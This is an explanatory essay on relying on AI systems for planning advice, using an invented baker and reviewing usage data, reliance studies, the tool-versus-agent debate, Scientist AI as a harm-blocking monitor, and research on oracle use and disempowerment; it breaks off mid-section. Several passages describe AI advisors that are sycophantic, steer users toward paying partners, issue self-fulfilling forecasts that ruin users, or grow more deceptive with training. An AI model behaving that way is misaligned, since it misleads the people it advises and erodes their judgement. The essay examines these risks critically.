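# AI as an Advisor for Human Planning: When Its Advice Can Be Relied On

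## What it means to take planning advice from an AI

Planning means deciding in advance how to reach a goal. People have long taken planning advice from relatives, accountants, doctors and consultants, and since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, many also take it from AI systems. Most of these systems, including OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on language models, which are trained on text and answer in text. A person can type a question about a job offer, a loan or a change in the law and get a recommendation, a forecast or a full plan within seconds.

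An AI system serves as an *advisor* when it recommends, forecasts or drafts a plan but a person makes the decision. It serves as an *agent* when it carries out actions, such as sending an email or making a payment. The same product can do both, so the terms describe roles rather than kinds of software.

### How common the practice is

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) provides the most direct count of people asking an AI what to do. The company took a random sample of 1 million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered it for unique users, which left about 639,000. An automated classifier identified 37,657 of these, roughly 6%, as conversations in which somebody sought personal guidance. The company's summary mentions the 6% next to the 1 million, which can mislead readers into thinking it is a share of the full sample. Four topics made up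 76% of the guidance conversations: health and wellness (27%), professional and career questions (26%), relationships (12%) and personal finance (11%).

The 6% figure probably understates the share of conversations that involve planning advice, because Anthropic counted only those in which people asked what they specifically should do in their personal lives, such as "Should I…?" or "What do I do about…?". It excluded requests for objective information or general opinions. Asking whether to take a job in another city therefore counts, but asking what rents are like there does not, even if the answer settles the decision. A civil servant's request for policy options would presumably be excluded too, since it does not concern her own life.

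The figure also doesn't describe the public. Anthropic warns that Claude's users are not a representative sample, and Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026, found that only 6% said they ever use Claude, against 44% for ChatGPT and 24% for Google's Gemini. Claude and ChatGPT users also seem to want different things. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) puts computer programming at 4.2% of ChatGPT messages and cites an earlier analysis that put it at 33% of work-related Claude conversations. The two percentages have different bases, but the paper attributes part of the gap to differences in who uses each product.

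A wider definition gives a much larger number. Chatterji and colleagues classified about a million ChatGPT messages, sent between May 2024 and June 2025, by the user's intent. They labelled 49% "Asking" (seeking information or clarification to inform a decision), 40% "Doing" (requesting a piece of output or a completed task) and 11% "Expressing". "Asking" includes many messages that nobody would call planning. The paper's separate classification by topic is closer to planning. A runner who asks for the Boston Marathon qualifying times is seeking information, while one who asks for a training plan to suit her goals and current fitness is seeking "Practical Guidance", the most common use. More recently, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported that "doing" now dominates at work, while "asking" is still the largest category outside work.

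About half of US adults (49%) told Pew Research Center that they use chatbots, up from a third in 2024. One in five had used them for medical advice and one in ten for emotional support or advice. The survey reports no figures for career or money decisions. In Britain, Uswitch's *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026) reports that 43% of adults have asked a chatbot for advice on something personal, and 18% have acted on such advice without a second opinion. Uswitch is a price-comparison firm reporting its own poll, so these two figures are a rough indication at best.

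### The steps of a plan

Suppose a baker has one shop that does well and is thinking of opening a second. She would gain 40,000 if the second shop succeeded and lose 60,000 if it failed.

Her first step is to set the goal. She may want more income, a business large enough to hand on to two children, or only to keep a rival off the site, and each favours a different plan. An advisor can ask questions that help her identify her aims and can point out where they conflict. But it cannot tell her which should matter more to her, at least not in the way it can tell her how a lease works.

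She then needs options. People in her position often start with two (open or don't), and an advisor can add others, such as a market stall, a delivery round, or a short lease with a right to renew. A poor suggestion does little harm at this stage beyond taking time to read. Errors do more harm at the next step, when she forecasts what each option would bring. For this she needs a *conditional forecast*, which predicts what will happen if she takes a particular action. An example is whether her second shop will survive if she signs the lease. This is harder to check than an ordinary forecast, such as how many bakeries in the town will close next year, because if she never signs the lease nobody will find out whether the shop would have survived.

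The baker chooses by comparing the forecasts with her goal. An advisor may recommend an option and give reasons, but she makes the decision and lives with its consequences. Somebody then has to carry out the plan by signing the lease, hiring two people and ordering an oven. Once the shop is open, she will have to revise the plan, because takings will differ from what she expected. Many people don't keep their forecasts, but if she has kept hers, an advisor can compare it with the first three months and suggest whether to carry on, change the opening hours or give up the business early.

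An advisor and an agent differ most clearly when the plan is carried out. If an advisor drafts the offer to the landlord, the baker can correct the rent figure before she sends it. An agent sends the offer itself, so a mistaken figure may reach the landlord before she sees it. An agent may also have to make small choices along the way that she never knew were open, such as which supplier or delivery date to use.

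An AI can produce something for the user and still be an advisor rather than an agent. A request for a written business plan would count as "Doing" in the OpenAI data, but the person who receives the plan can still choose not to use it. Chatterji and colleagues draw a related distinction, borrowed from an economic model by Ide and Talamas, between AI co-workers, which produce output, and AI co-pilots, which improve a person's own problem-solving. They argue that much of ChatGPT's economic value comes from supporting decisions.

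### The baker's break-even point

The invented figures allow a calculation that shows what the baker needs from an advisor. Let *p* be the probability that the second shop works. Then 1 − *p* is the probability that it fails, and the average result of opening, over many shops just like hers, is

*p* × 40,000 − (1 − *p*) × 60,000 = 100,000 × *p* − 60,000.

Not opening brings 0. The two choices are equally good when 100,000 × *p* = 60,000, so her break-even probability is 0.6, or 60%. She should open if *p* is higher than that and not if it is lower. At 70%, opening gains her 10,000 on average, and at 50% it loses her 10,000. For any bet like this, the break-even probability is the possible loss divided by the sum of the possible loss and the possible gain.

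A 50% chance of success is not enough, because she stands to lose more than she stands to gain. Advice changes her decision only if it moves her estimate across the 60% threshold. An advisor that moves her from 65% to 80% may make her feel better about opening, but she would have opened anyway.

The calculation makes two crude assumptions, that there are only two outcomes and that she cares only about the average amount of money. If losing 60,000 would also make her lose the first shop, she might reasonably treat the loss as 90,000, and the break-even point would rise to 90,000 ÷ 130,000, or about 69%. An advisor can do this arithmetic, but she has to decide whether to count the loss as 90,000. If the advisor recommends opening without giving a probability, she cannot apply her own threshold.

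### Trust and reliance

Suppose the advisor tells her to open. *Trust* is her belief that the advisor will serve her well. *Reliance* is what she does with the advice, whether or not she trusts the advisor. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), which reviewed 22 experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice, separates the two because ratings of trust do not show whether people follow the right advice. Someone may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, while someone else may distrust it but use it because they have nobody else to ask.

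Reliance can go wrong in two directions. The following cases, all invented, concern the baker's lease and her budget.

- **Over-reliance** is following advice that is wrong. The advisor states that the lease lets her leave after two years. It does not, but she signs without reading the clause.
- **Under-reliance** is rejecting advice that is right. The advisor points out that the quoted rent leaves out the service charge. She assumes that a machine cannot know such things and budgets for the rent alone.
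- **Appropriate reliance** is following the advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. She adds the service charge to her budget, checks the clause about leaving, finds the mistake and negotiates.

Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A baker who accepts everything from a fairly accurate advisor will do well on most days, but she is merely complying, and she will follow its bad advice too.

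Most experiments on this subject use what psychologists call a judge-advisor set-up, in which one party gives advice and the other, the judge, makes the final decision. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants first decided alone, then saw the advice, and then could change their minds. The first decision is recorded because, if the baker ends up agreeing with the advisor, she may have followed the advice or may have thought so all along. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a simple count of agreement cannot separate the two. When the first decision and the advice differ, and one of them is correct, there are four possible results, named below as in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025).

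| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance (under-reliance) |

Researchers disagree about how to count the remaining cases. If the baker and the advisor both overlook the quiet summer months, researchers using an older method count this as over-reliance because she ended up with the advisor's wrong answer. Those using a newer method leave the case out because the advice did not change her mind. Raees and Papangelis found ten experiments using each method, so two studies that report a rate of over-reliance may have counted different things.

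The base of a percentage also needs checking. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, the teams missed 3.9% of the opportunities for help, and the advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases in which they had been right at first. Under-reliance was more frequent by these measures, although the two rates have different bases. The 1.7% is also an average, and over-reliance rose above 10% when two AI systems gave the same wrong answer.

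Most of the tasks in this research have known answers, as quiz questions do, but plans don't. If the baker's shop has a 70% chance of success, the baker is right to open it, even though it will fail three times in ten. Calling the advice wrong because the shop failed would mistake bad luck for a bad decision. For a plan, "right" has to mean something like the best recommendation that the information available at the time could support, which is much harder to establish. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have barely begun to develop measures for this kind of open-ended output.

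### What reliable advice requires

Suppose the advisor estimates that the baker has a 70% chance of success and recommends opening. Whether she should act on this advice depends on three conditions.

One is *competence*, which means the advice must draw on facts that bear on her case and lead to a plan that would work. If 60% of second bakeries succeeded and the advisor answered "60%" to everyone who asked, its answer would be correct on average but useless to her, because it would be the same for a good site and a bad one.

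Another is *honest odds*. When an advisor says 70%, the event should happen about 70% of the time, which forecasters call calibration. If shops given a 70% chance succeed only 55% of the time, bakers who open on that advice lose an average of 5,000 each, instead of gaining the 10,000 that the stated odds implied. An advisor may understand the bakery trade well and still overstate the odds.

The last condition is *loyalty to the person's goals*. Loyalty here describes which goals the recommendations serve and implies nothing about the AI's feelings. An advisor fails this condition if it recommends opening because the baker sounded keen, or if it steers her towards a lender that pays the company behind it. It also fails, less visibly, if it plans for the highest profit after she has said that she wants her Sundays free. The first failure is a form of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or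 praising the user more than the facts support. Anthropic also measured sycophancy in its guidance conversations. It is hard to detect within a single conversation because a flattering yes can read exactly like a well-founded one.

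## Whether to want an AI advisor at all: the case for and against

Some writers on AI think very capable systems would be much safer if they only gave advice and left decisions to people. Others think this arrangement is less safe than it sounds, or that people will not keep to it for long. The dispute began over hypothetical machines far more capable than any that existed at the time, but much of it also applies to a chatbot answering a question about a shop.

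### The route planner

The Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the risks of AI more intelligent than humans, hoped to work out how to give such an AI goals in harmony with human ones before anyone switched it on. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, assessed the Institute in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%, even if 100 highly qualified people had checked the AI's design, mainly because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them. He thought the Institute had overlooked a safer option, which he called "tool AI".

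His model was Google Maps. It considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two programs that share a first step, in which the program calculates which action would do most to increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data. They differ in what follows:

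- A tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the recommended action, its likely effects and the other options that scored well.
- An agent carries out the action.

If the goal is to maximize the baker's profit over five years, a tool might rank a shop on the market square first and a market stall second, while an agent would go on to sign the lease for the shop.

A tool of this kind can misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone, because it has no goal that a deceived user would help it reach. He also answered the objection that a planning system must gather data, which is itself a form of action. He replied that a tool could take its data as given and recommend collecting more. The baker's advisor would suggest that she count the passers-by on three Saturdays, and she could decide whether to do so.

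The proposal's main attraction is that a person sees the plan before anyone carries it out. In a later exchange with his critics, Karnofsky described a cycle in which people run the program, query it about the effects of its plan, and adjust it until the plan looks safe before carrying the plan out by other means. They would automate more of the work once the program had repeatedly produced good plans.

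### What it takes to explain a plan

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, argued in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that "show the user a plan" is simple to state in English but not to implement. He listed four parts of the machine that nobody had said how to build. These parts would work out what the user wants, predict consequences, find a good plan without examining every possible one, and explain the plan to the user.

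Finding a plan is harder than the comparison with a map suggests. Yudkowsky's example is the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can count the moves in a given solution, but it took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve every position in 20 or fewer. Most real problems are much less tidy. An advisor's "best" plan for the baker can only be the best of the plans its search found.

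Explaining the advice is a more serious difficulty. If someone asks why the chess computer Deep Blue recommends moving a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If an AI proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check for themselves even that the protein will fold as predicted. Developers could tell the program to prefer plans that users will understand, but it would then be choosing its words by their predicted effect on a person. Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with an example borrowed from a commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The program replies that death is certain and close, and this answer alone drives the patient to despair and suicide, which ends the disease at no cost.

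A summary also has to leave things out, since every plan has countless effects. Yudkowsky imagined two ways of rescuing a grandmother from a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A program that doesn't know people value music may not list the loss as an effect. The baker could receive an accurate account of costs and takings that omits the seven-day week, the one fact that would have changed her mind.

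Karnofsky answered that software developers have met such problems before. Few people could make sense of the raw calculations inside Google Maps, but they can judge the result from the route on the screen. He also wanted a fixed method of display, so that the software would not choose its wording for its effect on the reader. Yudkowsky doubted that a fixed method could put a superhuman machine's plans into human terms. Whether it could seems to depend on the plan. A fixed display is enough for a cash-flow forecast, which an accountant can follow line by line, but probably not for the protein.

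Yudkowsky's reply weakens the claim that a system is safe because it only makes suggestions, but it doesn't show that agents are as safe as tools. He allowed that such a planning system might be the best solution, but objected to treating it as the obvious one. He also admitted that he had made little progress in saying precisely what a human's approval adds.

### Why tools tend to become agents

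Even if tool AIs are safer than agents, people may not stick to them. The independent writer Gwern Branwen gave two reasons in his essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). First, an agent acts without waiting for a person, which gives its users an advantage over competitors without one. Second, an agent will become better at working things out, because it can learn which data to study, how long to calculate and when to look something up by the same methods it uses to learn to act.

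The first reason is strong for small, frequent decisions and weak for large, rare ones. Suppose the invented baker places 40 orders a week with suppliers and takes three minutes to approve each. That adds up to two hours a week, or about 100 hours a year, and she will soon be tempted to let the software buy the flour without her approval. Yudkowsky had already pointed out that most software works this way; a car, for example, changes its fuel mix without the driver's approval. The baker signs a lease perhaps once in five years, so she can easily spend a whole day reading it. Competition can still put pressure on a large decision, for instance if a rival with a faster system takes the site while she is reading.

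The second reason makes it harder to distinguish tools from agents. A chatbot that can search the web will usually give better advice about local rents than one that cannot, but searching is a small action. Karnofsky allowed for this by letting a tool take a fixed set of simple, safe actions to collect data. In practice, whether a system can change things or only read them matters more than whether it acts at all. An advisor that writes to the landlord can commit the baker to something, while one that only looks up rents cannot.

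Karnofsky later lost some confidence in the idea. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he explained that he had once suspected the distinction between tools and agents was why AI experts seemed unconcerned about the risks. In his longer account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he added that he had seen no AI researchers make this argument, which made him doubt that the distinction was important at all. He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. He thought this might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool, and modern methods seemed to him to make it very hard to see how a system reached its answer. He still thought the tool approach had some potential, but saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.

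The chatbots that arrived a few years later fit neither side's picture well. They cover far more subjects than a route planner, and many people use them only for answers, much as Karnofsky expected. But a language model has no separate scoring step that its developers can print out, so it lacks the transparency he hoped for. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the leading AI companies were concentrating on general-purpose agents by 2025, roughly as Branwen's argument would predict.

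### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Mila institute in Montreal, and his co-authors responded to this trend by proposing "Scientist AI", a system that does not pursue goals in the world. Unlike Karnofsky's tool, which still searches for the action that maximises something, Scientist AI would only explain and predict. Its world model would generate theories to explain the observed data, and its inference machine would use them to answer questions with probabilities.

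Both parts keep track of uncertainty, and an invented example shows why that matters for planning. Takings at the baker's first shop fell last summer. The data fit two theories, roadworks (60% likely) and a new café nearby (40% likely). A second shop would have an 80% chance of success if the cause was the roadworks and a 40% chance if it was the café. An advisor that settles on the likelier theory will report 80%. One that keeps both in play will report

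0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 40% = 64%.

Both figures are above the baker's break-even point of 60%, but the first implies an average gain of 20,000 and the second only 4,000. She can also see from the second that she should find out about the café before she signs.

To keep a system built to predict from developing goals, Bengio and colleagues propose a training objective that does not depend on the system's dealings with the real world, so that training cannot reward it for influencing events. This objective has a single best solution, and more computing power should bring the system closer to it. They contrast this with evidence that current systems become more prone to deceptive behaviour as developers train them with more computing power. The paper sets out a research plan, so "safe by design" is an aim that still needs testing.

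Scientist AI could also serve as a check on agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause various harms, and block the action if the risk exceeded a limit people had set. The baker might let an agent negotiate with landlords but have Scientist AI block any offer with more than a 5% chance of leaving her unable to pay the rent.

### When only a person carries out the plan

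None of these designs makes a plan harmless. Most obviously, the user may intend harm. Bengio and colleagues list misuse by malicious people among the risks of AI, and leaving the decision to a human offers no protection when that human is malicious. Plans can also harm well-meaning users, even if the AI has no motives.

One way this happens is through the search for the best plan. Scientist AI forecasts the results of an option, but somebody still has to supply the options, and it would be natural to generate many and keep the one with the best forecast. Suppose an advisor considers 1,000 plans for the baker's second shop, each with a true 50% chance of success. Its estimates are right on average, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest estimate will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the truth, or roughly 82%. The baker sees 82%, opens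 the shop and loses 10,000 on average. If the standard deviation were 3 points, the highest estimate would be about 60%, and she would at least hesitate. A long search therefore needs more accurate forecasts than a short one.

A forecast can also change what it predicts. Suppose the baker has already signed the lease, and her bank will read the advisor's forecast before deciding whether to lend her the money for an oven. If the forecast is 70%, the bank lends and the shop has a 70% chance of success. If it is 10%, the bank refuses and the shop has a 10% chance. Either forecast would prove accurate over many such shops. Now suppose developers train the advisor on the results of its own forecasts, rewarding it for a small squared gap between forecast and outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. When a forecast *p* comes true at the rate *p*, the average squared gap is *p* × (1 −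 *p*), which is 0.21 at 70% and 0.09 at 10%. Because failure is easier to predict in this case, the advisor would earn more reward for the 10% forecast, even though that forecast would ruin the baker.

Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and give the example of election forecasts that influence the result. They propose asking the system what would happen if it did not exist or had no effect on anything else. This removes the reward for steering events, but the forecast can then be wrong in the real world, where people act on it. If the advisor answers 50% on that basis, and the bank reads the answer and refuses the baker's loan, her shop's real chance falls to 10%.

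Whether to call any of this manipulation depends partly on how the word is defined, since manipulation between people usually implies intent and a program of Karnofsky's kind has none. Knowing how the developers chose which answers to reward would be more useful to the baker. If they rewarded answers that matched the facts, without letting the answers influence the facts, a misleading answer is an error that better data may correct. If they rewarded answers that made users come back or give high ratings, training may have strengthened misleading answers that people like, and these can push her towards a decision even though the advisor takes no action itself.

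Her approval is still useful because she knows things about the street and her staff that she never typed in, and she can wait a week or ask her accountant. These advantages disappear if she approves whatever she reads.

### Tools for foresight and agreement

The present case for AI advisors rests more on what they might help people do than on safety. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) argue that some AI applications could help humanity with existential risks, meaning threats to its survival or long-term future. Forecasting tools could warn people of problems earlier. They could also bring rival parties' expectations closer together if the parties trusted the same tool because of its record. Negotiation tools could search for agreements that busy human negotiators miss and process confidential information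 without revealing it to the other side.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that speeding up work on such tools matters even though companies will presumably build many of them anyway. When AI is improving quickly, a speed-up of a few months could make a protective tool available before the danger it addresses. Their suggestions include collecting examples of decision-making mistakes to train AI on and building tests of how well a tool negotiates. They would like perhaps 30% of the people who work on existential risk to focus on this now. They also warn that coordination tools could help a small group seize and keep power, and that tools for making binding commitments could make threats more credible or lock in choices that people later regret.

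Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* has since described such tools in more detail. It includes a group of personal assistants, called "angels-on-the-shoulder", that are meant to bring people's decisions closer to the best they could make. One would prepare a briefing before a decision, another would ask questions to help people understand themselves, as a coach would, and a third would warn them when they were about to do something they might regret. The third could send the baker a note at eleven at night that she is about to accept a lease with Sunday trading, three weeks after she wrote that she wanted her Sundays free. Other sketches describe tools that would recommend content people would endorse in the long run, rather than what they will click on next, as many existing feeds do. All of these tools depend on the system's picture of the baker's long-term values,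 which she would need to be able to see and correct.

Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness* proposes, among other tools, forecasts on demand at the level of the best human forecasters, and "scenario planning on tap", which would let people explore the likely results of a course of action. A reader with experience of scenario planning objected that much of its value comes from getting the relevant people into a room to think about the future. If software did that work, decision-makers might lose the skill, and they might consider fewer options because people with local knowledge no longer contributed. The objection is strongest when the planners will later have to improvise. For example, a baker who has worked through a bad-winter scenario will probably recognise a bad winter sooner than one who has only read a summary of the scenario.

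These proposals give good reasons to build and test such tools, but little evidence about how well the tools would work.

### Could shared advisors help rivals cooperate?

Ben Goldhaber makes the most ambitious claim for AI advisors in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*. He is concerned about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design better AI systems and progress runs out of control. He sets three conditions: people turn to AI advisors they trust, the trust is well placed because the advisors use reliable methods for finding the truth, and the methods are shared, so that different advisors and people can trust one another's reasoning. If all three hold, he argues, the advisors would warn against an intelligence explosion if and only if it was a real danger, and humanity could act together on the warning. He insists that nobody should build the advisors to favour a particular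 policy, since that would destroy the trust the idea depends on.

He describes two ways this could happen. Members of the public might each learn from their own advisor that they stood to lose, and also realise that almost everyone else was hearing the same. Knowing this matters because people often keep quiet about a view they think few others share. Governments might understand their rivals' position better and avoid taking a disastrous step through misjudgement.

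People who share an understanding of their situation may still fail to cooperate. Suppose two bakeries are deciding whether to open on Sundays, leaving competition law aside. If both stay closed, each earns 10. If both open, each earns 7. If only one opens, it earns 14 and the other earns 5. Perfect advisors would tell both owners that opening earns more whatever the other does, so both would open and earn 7 instead of 10. If opening alone earned 9 instead of 14, each owner would do better to stay closed when they expected the other to do the same, and shared advice might be enough for them to cooperate.

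Goldhaber's argument works directly in the second case, so it depends on whether an intelligence explosion would be bad even for the country or company that got there first. If the winner could expect a decisive advantage, honest advice might strengthen the case for racing. The rivals would then also need an agreement, with a way for each to check that the others were complying. Goldhaber expects AI advisors to help design the hardware and institutions for these checks, and Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt list treaty verification among the tools they want.

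Goldhaber also lists six doubts of his own. The most damaging to the argument is that it may be too hard to validate advice as wise and accurate. He assumes that the advisors will produce good answers, but the public has to know this before its trust can be well placed. People can't wait to see whether advice about a unique event turns out well, so they would have to validate it with other evidence. The same problem leads to his worry about "truth-washing", in which developers falsely claim that their AI is truthful. Auditors with a sound test could expose false claims, but without one buyers would have to rely on reputation.

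Sycophancy is closer to an engineering problem. An advisor that tells each user what that user already believes would defeat the third condition, since no shared view could emerge, but developers can measure the fault and train against it. They may lack the incentive if users prefer flattery, which Goldhaber thinks the average user might. Developers can also measure and correct bias in a single product, although he notes that AI companies have a commercial reason to play down catastrophic risks. Bias becomes more serious when everyone uses the same methods, because advisors with a common fault will agree, while rivals with different faults might expose one another's mistakes. The teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* were more easily misled when two AI systems gave the same wrong answer. The shared reasoning that Goldhaber needs for coordination would therefore also make a shared error harder to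 notice.

He worries that trustworthy advisors may take longer to build than merely clever ones. This doesn't make the reasoning wrong, but it could make it irrelevant if the advisors arrive after the decisions they were meant to inform. More money and effort would help, as Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt propose.

The remaining doubt, disempowerment, is different because better engineering could make it worse. Goldhaber fears that even advisors without full autonomy could begin a gradual shift towards a world in which people no longer really decide. People stay alert when an advisor is often wrong. But if the baker's advisor has been right about rents, staff and ovens for six years, she has good reason to stop checking its advice, and she may eventually lose the ability to check it, even though she still signs every lease herself. How much independence people lose in this way is an empirical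 question, and the answer depends a good deal on which parts of a plan they hand over.

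## Choosing which parts of a plan to hand over

If the baker's advisor misstates the rent on a site, she can find the mistake by reading the lease. She has no such check if the advisor assumes she wants the highest possible income when she would rather spend her evenings with her children. The plan will then be wrong for her even if the rent, the forecast and the arithmetic are all right.

### The same facts with a different goal

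Suppose the advisor correctly gives the second shop a 70% chance of success, so that opening it gains the baker 10,000 on average over two years, or about 100 working weeks. Suppose she also has three other options. All the figures are invented.

| Option | Average gain over two years | Family time over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Open the second shop | +10,000 | −1,000 hours |
| Run a market stall | +6,000 | −400 hours |
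| Change nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Pay someone to cover 8 hours a week at the first shop | −16,000 | +800 hours |

If she wants income, the second shop is the best plan and paying for cover is the worst, but the order reverses if she wants time with her family. An advisor that assumed she wanted income might not mention cover, because it loses money.

Most people want some of both. Let *v* be the value she puts on an hour with her family. The shop is worth 10,000 − 1,000 × *v* to her, the stall 6,000 − 400 × *v*, and the cover 800 × *v* − 16,000. The shop is best if *v* is below about 6.67, the stall if it is between 6.67 and 15, changing nothing if it is between 15 and 20, and the cover if it is above 20. If the advisor tells her the shop is best, it has in effect assumed that she values an hour with her family at less than about 6.67.

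*AgentHabit* (2026), which compares how AI agents handle everyday tasks, reports that models from Google and the Qwen family often fill in missing information without asking the user or stating what they assumed. Asking helps only if the questions are good. In a shopping test described in *Beyond expert users* (2026), no model recovered more than 54% of a simulated customer's preferences, even after using every turn it had. In a fifth of its questions, GPT-5.2 asked the customer to confirm something she had already made clear.

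None of the models in that test explained technical features without being asked, but people can't have a preference about something they have never heard of. The baker may have no view on a break clause until somebody explains that it would let her leave the lease early. The paper therefore argues that AI agents should help people form preferences as well as ask about them. Simulated customers have fixed preferences, so the 54% may not apply to real shoppers, whose wishes can change during the conversation.

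### Asking for a decision or for options

The wording of a question affects how much of the choice the baker hands over. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes people who treat a language model as an oracle, an all-knowing authority on subjective personal questions. The paper defines four oracle roles and pairs each with a role in which the model helps without settling the matter. The questions in the table are invented.

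| Task | Oracle role | Alternative role |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: "Is my landlord annoyed with me?" | Contextualizer: "What might explain his short reply?" |
| Judging right and wrong | Evaluator: "Is it unfair to ask my staff to work Sundays?" | Deliberator: "What would make Sunday shifts fair or unfair?" |
| Choosing an action | Decision-maker: "Should I open a second shop?" | Strategist: "How could I expand, and what would each way involve?" |
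| Writing | Ghost-writer: "Write to the landlord and ask for a lower rent." | Editor: "Make my letter to the landlord shorter." |

The choice between decision-maker and strategist matters most for planning. A decision-maker selects or approves one course of action, while a strategist sets out possible approaches and their consequences but leaves the selection to the user. In the baker's case, a strategist would give her the table of gains and hours and let her supply *v*.

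Cheng and colleagues had a language model sort more than 68,000 public prompts into these roles. Most came from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and had passed a filter that removed prompts with no personal element. The rest came from ThoughtTrace, a smaller collection from 2026. Only 18% of the WildChat prompts and 38% of the ThoughtTrace prompts fitted any of the eight roles. When people wanted help understanding somebody or judging right and wrong, they used AI as an oracle more than 90% of the time. When they were choosing what to do, they used it this way in 44% of WildChat cases and 45% of ThoughtTrace cases, so they asked for options slightly more often than for a decision.

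To study a longer period, the researchers collected chat histories donated by 52 Americans, containing 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. Among the donors' subjective personal questions, the share of oracle requests rose steadily. Decision-maker requests became more common, while strategist requests became less common.

Most donors misjudged their own habits. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent role, compared with the six or seven expected from guessing at random among eight roles. As a group they ranked decision-maker fourth, but it came first in their data. After seeing a report on their use, 23 said they used AI more than they wanted, 25 said about the right amount, and 4 said less than they wanted. One donor noticed a habit of asking AI to decide when under stress or facing a big decision, which is when a bad plan does the most harm.

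### How much the oracle findings show

The donors were an unusual group. Of 932 people who started the survey, 139 met the conditions, which included regularly using ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters, and 52 finished. People who will upload years of private conversations may differ from those who won't. The donors were also asked how much AI they wanted to use right after a report that divided their requests into "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself". The second label sounds more admirable, which may have made some donors less happy with their habits.

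The use of a language model to sort the messages is a smaller worry. On a sample of 219 messages, its labels agreed with those of each of two human experts about as well as the experts' labels agreed with each other. Raw agreement was only a little above 70%, but random errors of this size would tend to obscure a trend rather than create one. Errors could create a trend if people's phrasing changed over the years in a way the model misclassified.

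The rise over time was measured only among subjective personal questions, and it is weaker when all messages are counted. When Cheng and colleagues counted all the donated messages, including those about code and facts, oracle requests went from 7.3% to 13.0%, but the trend was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.11). The earliest period had 82 messages from 3 people, while the latest had 23,714 from all 52. In WildChat, only the rise in interpreter requests remained significant when all prompts were counted. A narrower analysis gives some support for a change in planning. Among all messages about work or learning, the odds that a message asked for a decision rose by about 35% a year from September 2024 to August 2026. Messages about relationships showed no such rise.

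It is harder to tell whether an oracle request gives up judgement at all. Cheng and colleagues list "Make a plan for what I should do this evening" as an example of the decision-maker role, and a request for some options for the evening as an example of the strategist role. But somebody who asks for a plan may dislike the restaurant and stay at home, while somebody who asks for options may take the first of three that the AI chose from hundreds by a standard she never sees. The roles describe how people ask a question, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't cover what people do with the answer. The researchers also decline to say which questions are reasonable to outsource.

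Wording may still matter because it affects the reply. Cheng and colleagues found that telling a model that the user wanted to figure the matter out themselves consistently reduced oracle-like answers. When the researchers had models pick the user's likely goal from a list of three, the commercial models picked getting a fast answer about half the time. The baker can state a different goal in one sentence at the start.

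### When a conversation risks disempowerment

A much larger study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for signs that advice had displaced people's judgement. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic. The study defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values.

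The study's example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure her into ranking economic needs above nature when she would not otherwise do so. Or she might see and value the forest accurately but, short of time, send in an AI-written comment that misstates her position. The second case, where she is pressured to change her priorities, is close to the problem of an unstated goal. Anthropic gives a similar example in its summary of the study, in which someone thinking of leaving a job begins to weigh titles and pay above the creative fulfilment they actually value.

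A person's true values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, meaning features of a conversation that could lead to one of these results. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 rated each relevant conversation from "none" to "severe". In the ratings for actions, asking "should I send this now?" counts as mild, regularly handing over significant decisions as moderate, and handing over many decisions across different parts of life as severe.

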